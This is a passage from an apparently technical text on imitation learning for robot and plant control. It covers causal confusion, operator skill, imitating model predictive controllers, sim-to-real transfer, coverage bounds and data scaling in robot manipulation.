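de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, traced this fault to networks that mistake an effect of the expert's action for its cause. Their illustration is a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that can see the light may fit the log by braking whenever it is on, and ignore the pedestrian ahead. The team tested the idea by adding the previous action to the inputs in several simulated tasks. In the video game Pong, the network with the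 extra input had a lower error on held-back examples but scored worse when it played.

de Haan and colleagues also point to a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-back actions better than one that did not. On the road it covered about half the distance, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely between runs.

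Leaving out the past does not always help, since some tasks need memory. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, found that networks with memory did better on most of their robot-arm tasks. When the robot had to place a square nut on a rod, the success rate was 78.0% with memory and 52.7% without. One reason may be that people act partly on what they have just done, so the past helps to explain the next action. An engineer can find out whether memory helps on a given plant only through rollouts.

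Current inputs can mislead the network as well as past ones. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a cup that always stands beside a bowl during recording. The network may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works only until someone moves one of them.

de Haan and colleagues' remedy was to train one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by testing in rollouts or by asking the expert about situations where the subsets led to different actions. Later methods need less of this. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) targets the previous action specifically and requires no access to the plant during training. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to identify misleading inputs, then masks them. On a simulated cart and pole, the result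 came close to that of a network whose misleading inputs the researchers had removed by hand. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked to discourage the network from relying on irrelevant parts of the image.

Copying can be hard to detect in ordinary driving records because the past largely determines what happens next. To test for it, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, kept one second of recorded motion and changed the destination, so that the same history could lead to a turn, a lane change or driving straight on. A planner that only extends its past motion cannot reach all these destinations. The researchers report that adding reinforcement learning improved on imitation alone.

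### Choosing operators and cleaning their records

Mandlekar and colleagues also measured how the operator's skill affects training. They sorted six people into three pairs by experience, and each person gave 50 demonstrations. On the square-nut task, networks with memory succeeded 66.0% of the time when trained on demonstrations from the most experienced pair, 45.3% with the middle pair and 39.3% with the least experienced. For the easier task of moving a can between bins, the figures were 99.3%, 95.3% and 92.0%.

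Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, used the same recordings to compare the value of demonstrations from operators with different levels of experience. When the networks had 25 seconds to place the nut, about 62 demonstrations from the least experienced pair of operators were as useful as 40 from the most experienced pair, a ratio of 1.55. Much of the gap arose because the networks had copied the inexperienced operators' slowness, and with 100 seconds allowed, the ratio fell to 1.11. On the can task, it fell only from 1.88 to 1.61, so the inexperienced operators' demonstrations of that task had other faults too.

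For the square nut, a set drawn half from each pair needed 13% more demonstrations than the two pairs' separate values would predict. These networks already output a mixture of bell curves, so inconsistent demonstrations can increase the number needed even when the output distribution prevents averaging. Weaker demonstrations that engineers already have can still help. In Mandlekar and colleagues' tests, adding the least experienced pair's 100 demonstrations to the best pair's 100 raised success from 66.0% to 73.3%.

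The inexperienced operators took 1.93 times as long per demonstration. Guo and colleagues calculate that using them for new recordings would save money only if they earned less than a third as much per hour as the experienced operators. Each group had only two people, so this threshold is more an example of the calculation than a general wage rule.

Training and better equipment can narrow the gap. Over five to seven weeks, six of the Maniformer team's operators went from about 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) tested a program that assists the operator during a gear-fitting task. With equal numbers of successful demonstrations, a network trained on assisted ones grasped the gear in 19 of 20 trials and inserted it in nine, while a network trained on unassisted ones grasped it in six and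 never inserted it. The number of successful demonstrations is therefore a poor guide to how well a network can learn from them.

Cleaning the recordings starts with marking where each demonstration begins and ends, and often where one stage of the task changes to the next. Idle time can cause problems because a network that learns to output zero while nothing changes may keep doing so forever in closed loop. Cutting a pause out of the middle of a demonstration is also risky if the network uses past inputs, because the cut creates a jump in the data that never happened.

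Engineers should also hold back whole demonstrations for checking the fit. Nechyba and Xu randomly divided moments from the same run between training and testing, so many test moments had near-identical neighbours in the training set. Their rollouts were a harder test because some started outside the range of the training data. Groucho's training data covered leans from 31.1 degrees on one side to 19.4 on the other, and the best network trained on his data recovered from starting leans of more than 67 degrees on both sides.

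A demonstration that succeeds may still not be worth keeping, because the network can learn its wasted motion. The Maniformer team found that networks reproduced about 90% of the extra distance in demonstrations with needless detours, but only 45% of the extra jerkiness. When 80% of the training data contained detours, the robot took 29% longer. The team recommends also checking path length, continuity and duration, but keeping movements made to look for something. Corrections after a real mistake are also worth keeping, because they may be the only examples of recovery.

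Several recent programs rank or prune demonstrations after collection, including CUPID, which estimates each demonstration's effect on closed-loop performance. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) argues for giving operators feedback while they are still recording, because filtering afterwards does not improve the next demonstration.

### Operators' experience in a rolling mill

A rolling mill thins steel by passing it between rolls. Its controls interfere with one another, so changing the gap between one pair of rolls can upset the setting of another. The Hitachi patent *A control device for controlling a controlled apparatus* (Nakajima, Saito and colleagues, 1996) describes a controller that starts from patterns set by the mill's operator. Each pattern draws on the operator's experience and gives commands for most or all of the mill's actuators together. A fuzzy-logic system, in which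 several rules can apply at once to different degrees, compares the mill's signals with the patterns and combines those that fit.

The patent adds a learning stage. While the mill runs, the controller analyses the effect of each pattern and derives new ones, for example with a neural network. The fuzzy system then selects from both the operator's patterns and the learned ones, and after enough time the learned patterns may replace the operator's entirely.

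Patterns that an operator sets in advance do not contain the reaction delays found in a moment-by-moment log. However, the operator must be able to state what to do, which people often cannot. Also, if two patterns correct the same defect in different ways, a blend of them may not correct it.

A patent has to explain how an invention works, but it doesn't have to show that the invention outperforms the existing controller. Hitachi's patent is therefore good evidence of how engineers planned to use operators' experience in heavy industry, but not that the controller made better steel. Showing that would require measurements of sheet from the same mill under both controllers, including after learned patterns had replaced the ones the operators knew.

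## Generating examples from simulation or an optimiser

A human operator can label only the situations they encounter, and often acts a fraction of a second late. An optimiser such as MPC can take any state of the plant, including one no operator would allow, and compute an action for that exact state. It can also produce many examples where recordings are scarce. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of* reports that the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks contains only 3,500 hours. But the computed actions are right for the optimiser's model of the plant, and the real plant may behave differently.

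### Copying a model predictive controller

Write κ(x) for the action that MPC would take in state x. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the range of states the controller should handle, and pick sample states x₁ to x_N from it.
2. At each sample state, solve the MPC problem, which gives the cheapest sequence of actions that respects the limits.
3. Store the state with the first action of that sequence, κ(xᵢ). Drop any state for which the solver finds no permissible sequence.
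4. Fit a network by minimising E(w), with κ(xᵢ) as the desired output.
5. Run the network in place of the optimiser, first in simulation and then on the plant.

In *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025) trained a network to imitate MPC on a simulated pendulum with a motor at its hinge. The pendulum's state consists of its angle and speed of rotation. The team solved the MPC problem at 350 evenly spaced points across the permitted states, then fitted a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, 151 parameters in total, to the solutions.

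They also used information that no human expert could supply. Once the solver has found the best action for a state, a further calculation gives the slope of the control law there, meaning how much the best action would change if the state changed slightly. The team added a term to the training error that compares the network's slope with the expert's:

E_slope(w) = (1/N) Σ ‖∂π(xᵢ; w)/∂x − ∂κ(xᵢ)/∂x‖²

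Training with this term would correct the earlier network whose k₁ was 10 instead of its expert's 12, because the squared difference in slope is 4 at every lean, however small. In Alsmeier and colleagues' test, the network trained on slopes matched the expert's actions more closely on average, and its closed-loop behaviour was closer to the MPC's. The spacing of the points and the steepness of the two control laws also bound the network's error, and this bound can help prove stability.

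### Swinging up a pendulum in the shortest time

In *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation*, De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to imitate an MPC that was far too slow to use directly, though an MPC for a simple pendulum may be fast enough. Their plant was a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a pendulum swings freely from the arm's end. The controller has to swing the pendulum up as quickly as possible and hold it there, without turning the arm past its limits. It receives the angles and speeds of the arm and pendulum, and sets the arm's acceleration.

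The MPC plans 60 steps of 0.03 seconds, and every plan has to finish with the pendulum upright. Finding a plan took 114 milliseconds on average, nearly four times as long as a step. Control of this kind is also hard to copy, because the fastest motion tends to use full acceleration one way and then the other, and a smooth network needs many examples close to the switch to reproduce it.

The network has three hidden layers of 512 neurons each and about 531,000 adjustable parameters. It takes the current state and the target state as inputs, and outputs an acceleration and an estimate of the time left until the pendulum reaches the target. A final layer replaces any acceleration that would break a limit with the nearest permitted one.

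De Baecke and colleagues first trained the network on 15,601 examples from a grid of states. They then ran 1,441 rounds in which they tested the network in simulation, picked states where it seemed to do badly, and had the MPC solve the problem from those states. The rounds produced 1,189,320 examples, and a filter that removes redundant ones kept 708,312.

| | MPC | Network on a laptop's main processor | Network on its graphics processor |
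|---|---|---|---|
| Average computing time | 114.2 ms | 4.8 ms | 0.4 ms |
| Longest computing time | 732.7 ms | 10.6 ms | 1.0 ms |
| Highest reliable rate, actions per second | 1.4 | 95 | 1,002 |

The loss of performance was modest. From 1,000 random starting states in simulation, the MPC brought the pendulum to the target within 3.6 seconds in 95.8% of runs, and the network did so in 95.7%. The network's median time was 20% longer, at 1.62 seconds compared with 1.35 for the MPC.

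In some runs the network beat its expert, the MPC. The MPC's solver improves an initial guess until no small change helps, so it can stop at a plan that is worse than a very different one. De Baecke and colleagues take the faster runs as evidence that the network generalises beyond its demonstrations. They may be right, but fitting the network to many plans could also have evened out the occasional bad one.

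A solver that stops at different plans from neighbouring states also creates the averaging problem that arises when human operators disagree. The team's remedy was to give each example a weight:

weight = q / (1 + e^{p(T − T̄)}) + (1 − q)

T is the time left in the example's own plan, and T̄ is the average time left for similar states on other trajectories. The constant p sets how sharply the weight falls, and q sets how far it can fall. An example from a slow plan has T well above T̄, so its weight drops towards 1 − q. Failures increased when the team removed the weighting. However, if swinging left and swinging right are equally fast, both sets of examples keep the same weight and the network may still average them.

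On the real pendulum, the network computed 250 actions a second and swung the pendulum up from hanging. The motion closely followed the simulation in the plotted run and in four repeats. The pendulum stayed up, although the acceleration oscillated rapidly near the upright position. The team attributed this to sensor noise and remaining differences between the model and the hardware. Five runs of one manoeuvre are a much narrower test than 1,000 simulated starts. The MPC was too slow to run on the same hardware for comparison.

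### Which states to solve

An even grid gives equal weight to every combination of measurements. For the cart and pole, these combinations include a cart at the right-hand end of the track moving right at full speed, which no push can save. They also include many states that a working controller would never reach, and the solver takes as long to solve those as the useful ones.

The waste grows with the number of measurements. Alsmeier and colleagues point out that dividing the spacing by γ takes about γⁿ times as many points when the state has n numbers. Their 350 points give about 19 levels for each of two numbers. The same density would take 122,500 points for the cart and pole's four numbers, or nearly four hours of solving at 114 milliseconds each. A quadrotor's state has twelve numbers, for its position, orientation and the rates at which they change. Its grid would have about 1.8 quadrillion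 points and take more than six million years to solve at the same speed.

Engineers can instead start the plant in some state, let the expert control it, and record the states along the way. This avoids generating examples for states that a competent controller would not visit. However, successive states are similar, which is one reason De Baecke and colleagues could discard 40% of their examples. The examples also miss states beside the path, as happened when Anavatti and colleagues trained their landing network on a single descent.

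Starting many short trajectories from scattered states is a sensible compromise. De Baecke and colleagues went further and used the network's own runs to choose where to start them. On a good run, the estimated time left should fall by 0.03 seconds at each 0.03-second step. If the estimate stalls or climbs, the network has probably made a mistake or reached a state it has not learned to handle. The team then requested new MPC solutions from that state or from those shortly before it, prioritising faults early in a run because their effects last longer.

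The standard alternative also queries the expert about states the network visits, but samples them without checking whether the network already handles them well. Selecting states by time left reached the same failure rate in about a third of the training time with less than half the data. The two methods were compared on one simulated plant, and selecting by time left only works for tasks that finish. Keeping a car in its lane has no end point, so an engineer would need another measure of progress.

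### When the expert knows more than the network

A simulator has the exact value of every quantity it simulates, including those that no sensor on the real machine measures. In teacher-student training, the teacher, which may be an MPC or another network, uses the simulator's full state s to choose an action κ(s). The student learns to reproduce that action from only o, the readings that the real machine will provide. If o is a camera image, the simulator has to draw it, as a program drew artificial roads for some of Pomerleau's early training.

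This arrangement is useful because it separates two hard problems. The teacher can choose actions without interpreting images, and the student can learn to interpret images with the correct action always available. Pan and colleagues used the same approach outside simulation, training a model car's controller to imitate an MPC that had better sensors.

It fails if o does not contain what the teacher's choice depended on. Several states s can produce the same readings o, and the student has to give one answer for all of them. Under squared error, its best answer is the average:

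π(o) = average of κ(s) over all states s that produce o

Suppose the teacher balances two poles, one at a time, and is told which one is on the cart. It uses k₁ = 12 for the 100-gram pole and k₁ = 16 for the 500-gram pole, which is enough to balance each. The student receives only the lean and its rate of change. With equal numbers of otherwise matching examples from each pole, it learns k₁ = 14. That is enough for the light pole, which needs 10.8, but too low for the heavy one, which needs 14.7 and so falls. Adding more examples in the same proportions would only bring the student's k₁ closer to 14.

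Here the student network could infer which pole it is balancing from a short history of leans and pushes, because with no push, a uniform one-metre pole of 500 grams accelerates about 24% faster from the same lean than the lighter one. Adding past pushes to the inputs brings back the risk that the network will copy them, so rollouts are needed to check for copying.

An extra sensor can also supply the missing information. Le Fil Robotique's *InsertAnything* (2026) describes a controller for fitting parts into holes that measures force at the gripper's fingertips, so it can search for the hole and correct its path when the hole's estimated position is wrong. The controller learned by trial and error in simulation, without a teacher, but a student would benefit from the same force measurements.

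Past observations don't help when the student must first act to get the information. For example, a spanner might be in one of two closed drawers. The teacher knows where it is and always opens the right drawer. The student can't tell which drawer holds it, so at best it chooses correctly half the time. If it opens the empty one, it has no example to follow, because the teacher never did that. The student needs examples of searching, but a teacher that knows where the spanner is has no reason to search. Restricting the teacher to the student's information for that part of the task would produce better examples, just as human operators gave better ones when they had to find things through the robot's cameras.

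Reinforcement learning in simulation needs no expert. A reward, a number that scores what happened, replaces the desired output, and the training program tries actions and makes those that lead to higher reward more likely. Understanding AI reports that this works for certain robot tasks such as walking, which the company Figure taught to a virtual copy of its Figure 02 humanoid in a physics simulator. Engineers must write a reward instead of finding someone who can show the right action, and if the reward omits something that matters, training won't optimise for it. Reinforcement learning also combines well with learning from an expert, since a network trained by reward on the simulator's full state can act as the teacher for a student with ordinary sensors.

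### Errors in the simulator

Suppose the MPC's model has a motor that responds instantly, but the real motor takes a tenth of a second to respond. Every computed push is then late on the real cart. Neither the training error nor a rollout in the same simulator can reveal the delay, because both rely on the same mistaken model. O’Shei (2026), in *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*, makes the general point that training in simulation fits a robot to the simulator's assumptions. Friction, looseness in the gears and sensor noise on the real machine may not match those assumptions.

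An optimiser can make errors in the model more harmful, because it searches for the plan that scores best under that model. If the model gives the tyres too much grip, the best-scoring plan may be one that relies on the extra grip. The better the optimiser searches, the more likely it is to find a plan that exploits such an error.

MIT's RoboBuilder project gives an idea of how large the gap between simulation and reality can be. According to the Russian article *ИИ спроектировал роботов для реальной полосы препятствий* (2026), AI agents designed robots for an obstacle course and wrote the programs for their motors. The researchers built 135 designs that had passed in simulation, and 66% of them also succeeded in reality, even though the simulator had been fitted to real measurements and video. Tyres slipped, joints came apart, gears disengaged and loads shifted on slopes. The robots were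 assembled by hand and ran agent-written programs, so the percentage is little evidence about neural controllers in particular, though a network trained in that simulator would also have had to deal with slipping tyres.

Engineers usually randomise the simulator to compensate for its differences from the real machine. For each run, the program draws the mass, friction, delays and sensor noise from ranges that engineers choose in the hope of including the real machine's values. A controller that works across all the variations at least does not depend on one exact value.

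With randomisation, each varied quantity acts like another dimension of the state, so trying ten values of each of three quantities makes a grid 1,000 times larger. Random draws avoid that growth but spread the examples more thinly. The controller may also become more cautious or more forceful than any one plant requires. For example, a fixed law for every pole from 100 to 500 grams needs k₁ above 14.7, so even the cart with the lightest pole must use a gain that high.

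If MPC solves each randomised case using that case's exact parameters, a student without memory learns the average action across cases, which dropped the heavy pole in the earlier example. Engineers can give the student a history from which to infer the variation, or use an expert whose single control law already suits the whole range.

In 2018, OpenAI used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a network to control a robot hand. The hand had to turn a block to one requested orientation after another. Reaching a similar level of skill took about three years of simulated practice without randomisation and about 100 years with it. On the real hand, the network trained with randomisation reached a median of 13 orientations in a row, compared with zero for the network trained without it.

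The examples still cover only the variations someone thought to simulate. Kunapuli and colleagues' quadrotor network performed worse with motor dynamics that were missing from its training. Training it on a wider range of masses would not have helped, because the simulator had no equation for the motors. Measurements from the real machine are the best way to find such an omission, and they can also narrow the ranges for quantities already in the model.

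Engineers can correct some of the remaining mismatch while the controller runs. De Baecke and colleagues tested a correction of this form:

u = u_network + K(x_predicted − x_measured)

The model predicts the state the plant should have reached after the last action, and the gain K converts any difference between the predicted and measured states into an extra control action. On simulated pendulums with one of five parameters changed by up to 50%, this method and a second one, which uses estimates of the plant's true parameters, both improved the overall success rate without retraining. Neither was better for every change. The corrections act on a difference after it appears, so they suit a slightly heavier pendulum better than, for example, a motor that has reached its limit.

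### Agents that build the simulation

Building a simulator takes skill, and researchers have begun to use coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, to do it. Cléo, an agent from December 2026, builds simulations, generates demonstrations and trains controllers without human demonstrations of the task. O'Shei discusses research by Kaiyuan Chen, Shuangyu Xie and their collaborators in which coding agents set up the simulation and write the reward.

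Le Fil Robotique's *RSR à base d'agents* (2026) describes a system that takes a video of the workspace and a description of the task, reconstructs the scene in simulation, develops a controller and runs it on the real robot, all in one loop. Starting from the actual workspace should reduce errors in the simulated layout and object shapes. A video shows much less about friction or weight, so that information has to come from runs on the robot.

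Such agents could make examples much easier to produce. But if one agent writes the physics, generates the demonstrations and decides what counts as success, a single misunderstanding can affect all three, and a high score in the simulator will not reveal it. Hardware tests therefore need a measure of success that someone has checked separately.

In ENPIRE, a project by Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley, AI coding agents train real robots. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* reports that each agent first builds an automatic reset and a success check, using some human feedback and a few minutes of video of good and bad attempts. The agent then chooses a training method, such as behaviour cloning or reinforcement learning, and revises it based on the results.

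The agents reached success rates of up to 99% on tasks such as cutting a cable tie and Push-T, in which the robot slides a T-shaped block into a set position. Eight robot stations, each with its own agent, took about two hours to reach full success on Push-T, compared with about five hours for a single station. All three coding agents tested on Push-T solved it in simulation, but two failed on real robots. The researchers attribute these failures to variable conditions such as friction and the way the block moved.

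## Measuring coverage and choosing what to collect

Recording another hour of data or solving another thousand MPC problems may not be worth the effort if the existing examples already cover the same situations. The total number of examples is a poor guide to coverage. The most direct measure is the distance from a new situation to the nearest example, because under some conditions that distance provably limits the network's error.

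### Distance to the nearest example

Let x be a new situation, xᵢ the nearest example and d the distance between them. To get from the network's action at x to the expert's action at x, go by way of the example. The network's action changes between x and xᵢ, the network and the expert differ at xᵢ, and the expert's action changes between xᵢ and x. The direct gap can't be larger than the sum of these steps:

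‖π(x) − κ(x)‖ ≤ ‖π(x) − π(xᵢ)‖ + ‖π(xᵢ) − κ(xᵢ)‖ + ‖κ(xᵢ) − κ(x)‖

Training has already measured the middle term, the error e at the example. If the network's action changes by at most L₁ per unit of distance and the expert's by at most L₂, then

action error at x ≤ e + (L₁ + L₂) d

L₁ and L₂ are Lipschitz constants. A 20-kilogram cart with the 100-gram pole needs a push of at least 3.4 newtons per degree of lean. If the network and the expert each change their push by at most 4 newtons per degree, so that L₁ + L₂ = 8, and e is 0.5 newtons, then the bound is 2.5 newtons a quarter of a degree from the nearest example and 40.5 newtons five degrees away.

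An error that large is possible. Suppose the examples stop at a lean of one degree, where the expert pushes with 4 newtons and the network with 3.5. The network's push could fall by 4 newtons for every degree beyond the last example without affecting the training error. At six degrees, the expert would push with 24 newtons and the network would push with 16.5 newtons in the wrong direction, an error of exactly 40.5 newtons.

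An error of 2.5 newtons can be enough to let the pole keep falling. When the pole leans 1.25 degrees, the expert pushes with 5 newtons, so the bound allows the network to push with only 2.5, but stopping the pole from falling further takes 4.3. The bound limits the error in the action, and an engineer still has to work out how that error affects the plant.

The constants are also hard to find. An engineer can get a safe value for L₁ from the weights by calculating how much each layer can magnify a difference in its input and multiplying the results. The product is often far too large because it assumes that every layer magnifies the same difference as much as it can. For L₂, an MPC solver can supply the slope at the states it has solved but not between them, and a human operator supplies no slope. Where the expert's best action jumps, as in De Baecke and colleagues' pendulum swing-up, no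 finite L₂ exists and the bound fails.

Measuring distance also requires a common scale that sets how many degrees of lean count the same as one metre per second of cart speed. Dividing each measurement by its spread in the examples is simple, but it gives a measurement that hardly affects the action as much weight as one that determines it. A better scale, where available, is the expert's slopes, meaning how much the expert's action changes as each measurement changes.

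### Why even grids fail

An even grid puts an example near every state in its range, but the number of points grows exponentially with the number of measurements, whether the points are recorded examples or MPC solutions. With 20 values for each measurement, the cart and pole has four measurements and needs 20⁴ = 160,000 points, while a quadrotor has twelve and needs 20¹², or about 4 × 10¹⁵.

The larger grid also gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose neighbouring values are half a unit apart, with one unit equivalent to a degree of lean. A state in the middle of a cell is a quarter of a unit from the nearest grid point along every axis, so with n measurements its distance is 0.25√n, which is 0.5 for the cart and 0.87 for the quadrotor. With the same constants, the bound rises from 4.5 newtons for the cart to 7.4 for the quadrotor.

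Networks trained on far fewer examples do control real machines, so the bound must often be pessimistic. One reason is that physics links the measurements, so most of the grid's combinations never occur in flight. A quadrotor that speeds up forwards, for example, also pitches forwards. Networks can also extrapolate well when the expert's rule is simple. Nechyba and Xu's network for Groucho recovered from leans more than twice as large as any in its training data. But extrapolation can also fail suddenly, as it did for Anavatti and colleagues' landing network.

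Distance is therefore more useful as a warning than as a guarantee. An engineer can log the distance to the nearest example at every step of a rollout and inspect the steps where it is largest, whether or not the run succeeded.

### How often a situation occurs

Distance takes no account of frequency. A single example on a wet floor puts every similar wet floor close to an example, even if the controller will spend hours there. Reinforcement-learning theory compares frequencies instead. Let p_use(x) be the share of its time that the controller spends in situation x, and p_ex(x) the share of the examples that come from x. Their density ratio is

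r(x) = p_use(x) / p_ex(x)

Write ε(x) for the network's error in x, and C for the largest density ratio in any situation. Then

average error in use = Σ p_use(x) ε(x) = Σ r(x) p_ex(x) ε(x) ≤ C × Σ p_ex(x) ε(x)

The last sum is the average error when situations occur as often as they do in the examples. Theorists call C a concentrability coefficient and use it to bound what a program can learn from a fixed log.

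Suppose a delivery robot will spend 2% of its time on wet floors, but only 0.02% of its examples come from them. The density ratio there is 100. If the network's average squared error on wet floors is 5, this adds 0.1 to the average error in use but only 0.001 to E(w), which is easy to miss. If the examples contain no wet floors at all, the ratio is infinite and the inequality puts no limit on the error in use.

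Recording more examples on wet floors is usually better than multiplying the training error on each existing wet-floor example by 100. The multiplication would give the average the right proportions, but in a set of a million examples, the average would depend heavily on 200 recordings and any flaws in them.

An engineer can estimate density ratios by training a classifier to distinguish inputs in the examples from an equal number of inputs from rollouts. If the classifier gives a probability c that an input came from a rollout, the density ratio is about c / (1 − c), so a probability of 0.99 gives a ratio of about 99. The rollouts must come from the controller being evaluated, because its mistakes lead it into situations that the expert never encountered. With camera input, the classifier may rely on a trivial difference, such as the morning light on the days of the rollouts.

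### Why distance between images means little

A picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, shows a white pole one pixel wide and 50 tall on a black background. If the pole moves one pixel to the side, 50 pixels turn black and 50 turn white, so the Euclidean distance between the two pictures is √100 = 10. If it moves 20 pixels, the distance is still 10. Brightening the background by 0.1, which requires no change in action, also gives a distance of almost exactly 10. McGahan and Treado's measure of similarity had the same weakness.

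Gao and colleagues point out that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction and contact uncertain, so even a distance of zero guarantees little.

The distance between a new input and the examples is more useful when measured with the values in one of the network's inner layers than with pixels, because training has shaped those values to respond to whatever affects the action. But they may not respond to anything that never affected the action in the examples. If nobody recorded a wet floor, the inner layer may give it almost the same values as a dry one, and the small distance would then fail to show that the examples don't cover wet floors.

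### Counting conditions

For tasks with camera input, engineers usually describe coverage by the conditions they can name and set, such as the type of object, the height of the table or the lighting. Robotics papers call these factors. Five factors with ten values each make 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations. If the engineer starts from one base combination and varies one factor at a time, they need to record only 1 + 5 × 9 = 46 of them.

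The cheaper plan determines the right action everywhere if the factors have separate effects that add up. Write u(a, b) for the right action when the two factors have values a and b, and let a₀ and b₀ be the base values. Then

u(a, b) = u(a, b₀) + u(a₀, b) − u(a₀, b₀)

and every term on the right comes from a setting that varies at most one factor. Often the effects don't add up. Holding a cart still on a gentle slope takes a force proportional to both its mass and the angle. Doubling either one doubles the force, and doubling both quadruples it, but the formula gives three times the force. Examples that vary one factor at a time cannot show a network whether to add the effects or multiply them, so it needs examples of the combinations or some other source of that knowledge.

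In *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how well networks trained by behavior cloning handle combinations of conditions that appeared only separately in the training data. In a simulator, they varied the object's texture, the table's texture, the object's position, the camera's position and the surrounding clutter, using ten values for each.

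When only two factors varied, plans that covered each value once came close to the success of recording all 100 combinations, with about 20 scene changes instead of 100. When all five factors varied, success was lower, and only one of the plans that needed few scene changes, called "stair", did much better than choosing combinations at random. The stair plan changes one factor at each step and leaves the others as they are, so the settings move further and further from the base. It needs about as many scene changes as varying one factor at a time from the base, but it records more unusual combinations. It was also the only plan that improved much when the number of demonstrations rose from 500 to 1,000.

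The team then had a real robot arm put a fork into a container in an office kitchen. Five factors with four values each give 1,024 combinations. The team recorded 16 of them, varying one factor at a time, with ten demonstrations in each. It then tested 90 combinations of two changes that had appeared only separately in the demonstrations. For one network, the team added BridgeData V2, a large collection of earlier recordings from other scenes, to the training data. The table shows successes out of nine for each pair of factors.

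| Pair of factors | Varied examples and earlier recordings | Varied examples only | Earlier recordings and unvaried examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork position, fork type | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Fork position, container | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Fork position, table height | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Fork position, table texture | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Fork type, container | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Fork type, table height | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Fork type, table texture | 8 | 4 | 2 |
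| Container, table height | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Container, table texture | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Table height, table texture | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Total out of 90 | 59 | 28 | 22 |

Gao, Xie and colleagues conclude that combining factors works best when at least one of them affects only appearance. Their counts support this only weakly, since pairs that include table texture succeeded 23 times out of 36 and the other pairs 36 times out of 54. Pairs that include fork type did much better, succeeding 32 times out of 36, and the team suggests that its forks were similar enough to need much the same motion. The worst pair was fork position and table height, which both change the grasp.

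It seems safest to vary a factor on its own when it barely changes the motion, and to record combinations of factors whose effects on the motion interact. If two of the five factors interact and each factor has ten values, recording all 100 combinations of those two and varying the other three singly takes 100 + 3 × 9 = 127 settings. At ten 25-second demonstrations per setting, recording takes about nine hours, compared with about 6,900 hours for all 100,000 combinations.

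The earlier recordings in BridgeData V2 mattered even more when the team moved the robot to two new kitchens. With them, the robot succeeded in 31 of 40 trials using the stair plan, 24 when the examples varied one factor at a time, and 1 when the examples had no variation. Without them, it failed all 40 trials using the stair plan but succeeded in 11 when the examples varied one factor at a time. A small set of examples may therefore cover a new place only because the network has already learned from many other examples, and which plan works better can depend on that earlier training.

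### More recordings or more places

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin and colleagues measured how a controller for a single task improves as its training data becomes more varied. They collected over 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers and ran more than 15,000 rollouts on real robots. For each of their first two tasks, pouring water and positioning a computer mouse, they recorded demonstrations in 32 places with a different object in each, trained networks on subsets of the data, and tested them in new places with new objects.

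The shortfall from a perfect score followed a power law,

1 − score ≈ β Xᵅ

where X is the number of places, each with its own object, β is a positive constant and α is negative. The number of demonstrations showed no such pattern once the places were fixed. With 8 places, performance levelled off at about 400 demonstrations, with 16 at about 800, and with 32 at about 1,600. If a team records 1,600 demonstrations in only 8 places, about 1,200 of them add almost nothing.

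Lin and colleagues recommend visiting as many places as possible, with one object and about 50 demonstrations in each. They tried this on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people recorded all the demonstrations for these two tasks in one afternoon. Success in unfamiliar places ranged from 85.0% to 92.5% across the four tasks.

Their power law predicts that positioning the mouse with a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places. This estimate is rough at best, because it is 37 times the largest number tested and the curve rests on six points. Going by the score of about 0.93 with 32 places, halving the remaining shortfall takes roughly four times as many places, which suggests why the last failures are so hard to eliminate.

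Later studies have trained networks in two stages, pre-training them on a large, general collection of recordings and then post-training them on a smaller set of robot demonstrations. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, pre-trained networks on up to 50,000 hours of video from head-mounted cameras, with records of the wearer's hand movements. They then post-trained each network on 50 demonstrations of each of 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, all recorded in one plain scene. The table gives the success rates in changed scenes.

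| Human video in pre-training | New backgrounds and table surfaces | New clutter, lighting and table height as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 hours | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 hours | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 hours | 73.2% | 42.9% |

In the plain scene, success was 87.9% without human video and between 87.4% and 89.0% with it. If the team had tested only there, they would have seen little or no benefit from the video. The rates in the table are somewhat inflated because the team reported the best saved version of the network for each kind of test, but this applies to every row.

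Ma and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of more hours of data from the effect of more variety. In one series of training sets, the number of tasks and scenes grew with the hours, from 62 tasks in 222 scenes at 100 hours to 2,288 tasks in 2,953 scenes at 5,000 hours. In the other series, even the 100-hour set contained all 2,288 tasks and 2,953 scenes. Success rose faster in the series where variety grew, and they conclude that hours and variety should grow together.

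That conclusion needs some care because both series end with the same 5,000-hour set, so the one that rises faster must start lower. With new backgrounds, the narrow series had a slope steeper by 4.73 percentage points for each tenfold increase in hours, which implies that the narrow 100-hour set did roughly 8 points worse than the varied one. For someone with a fixed number of hours to record, the more useful reading is that spreading them over more tasks and scenes gives a better controller.

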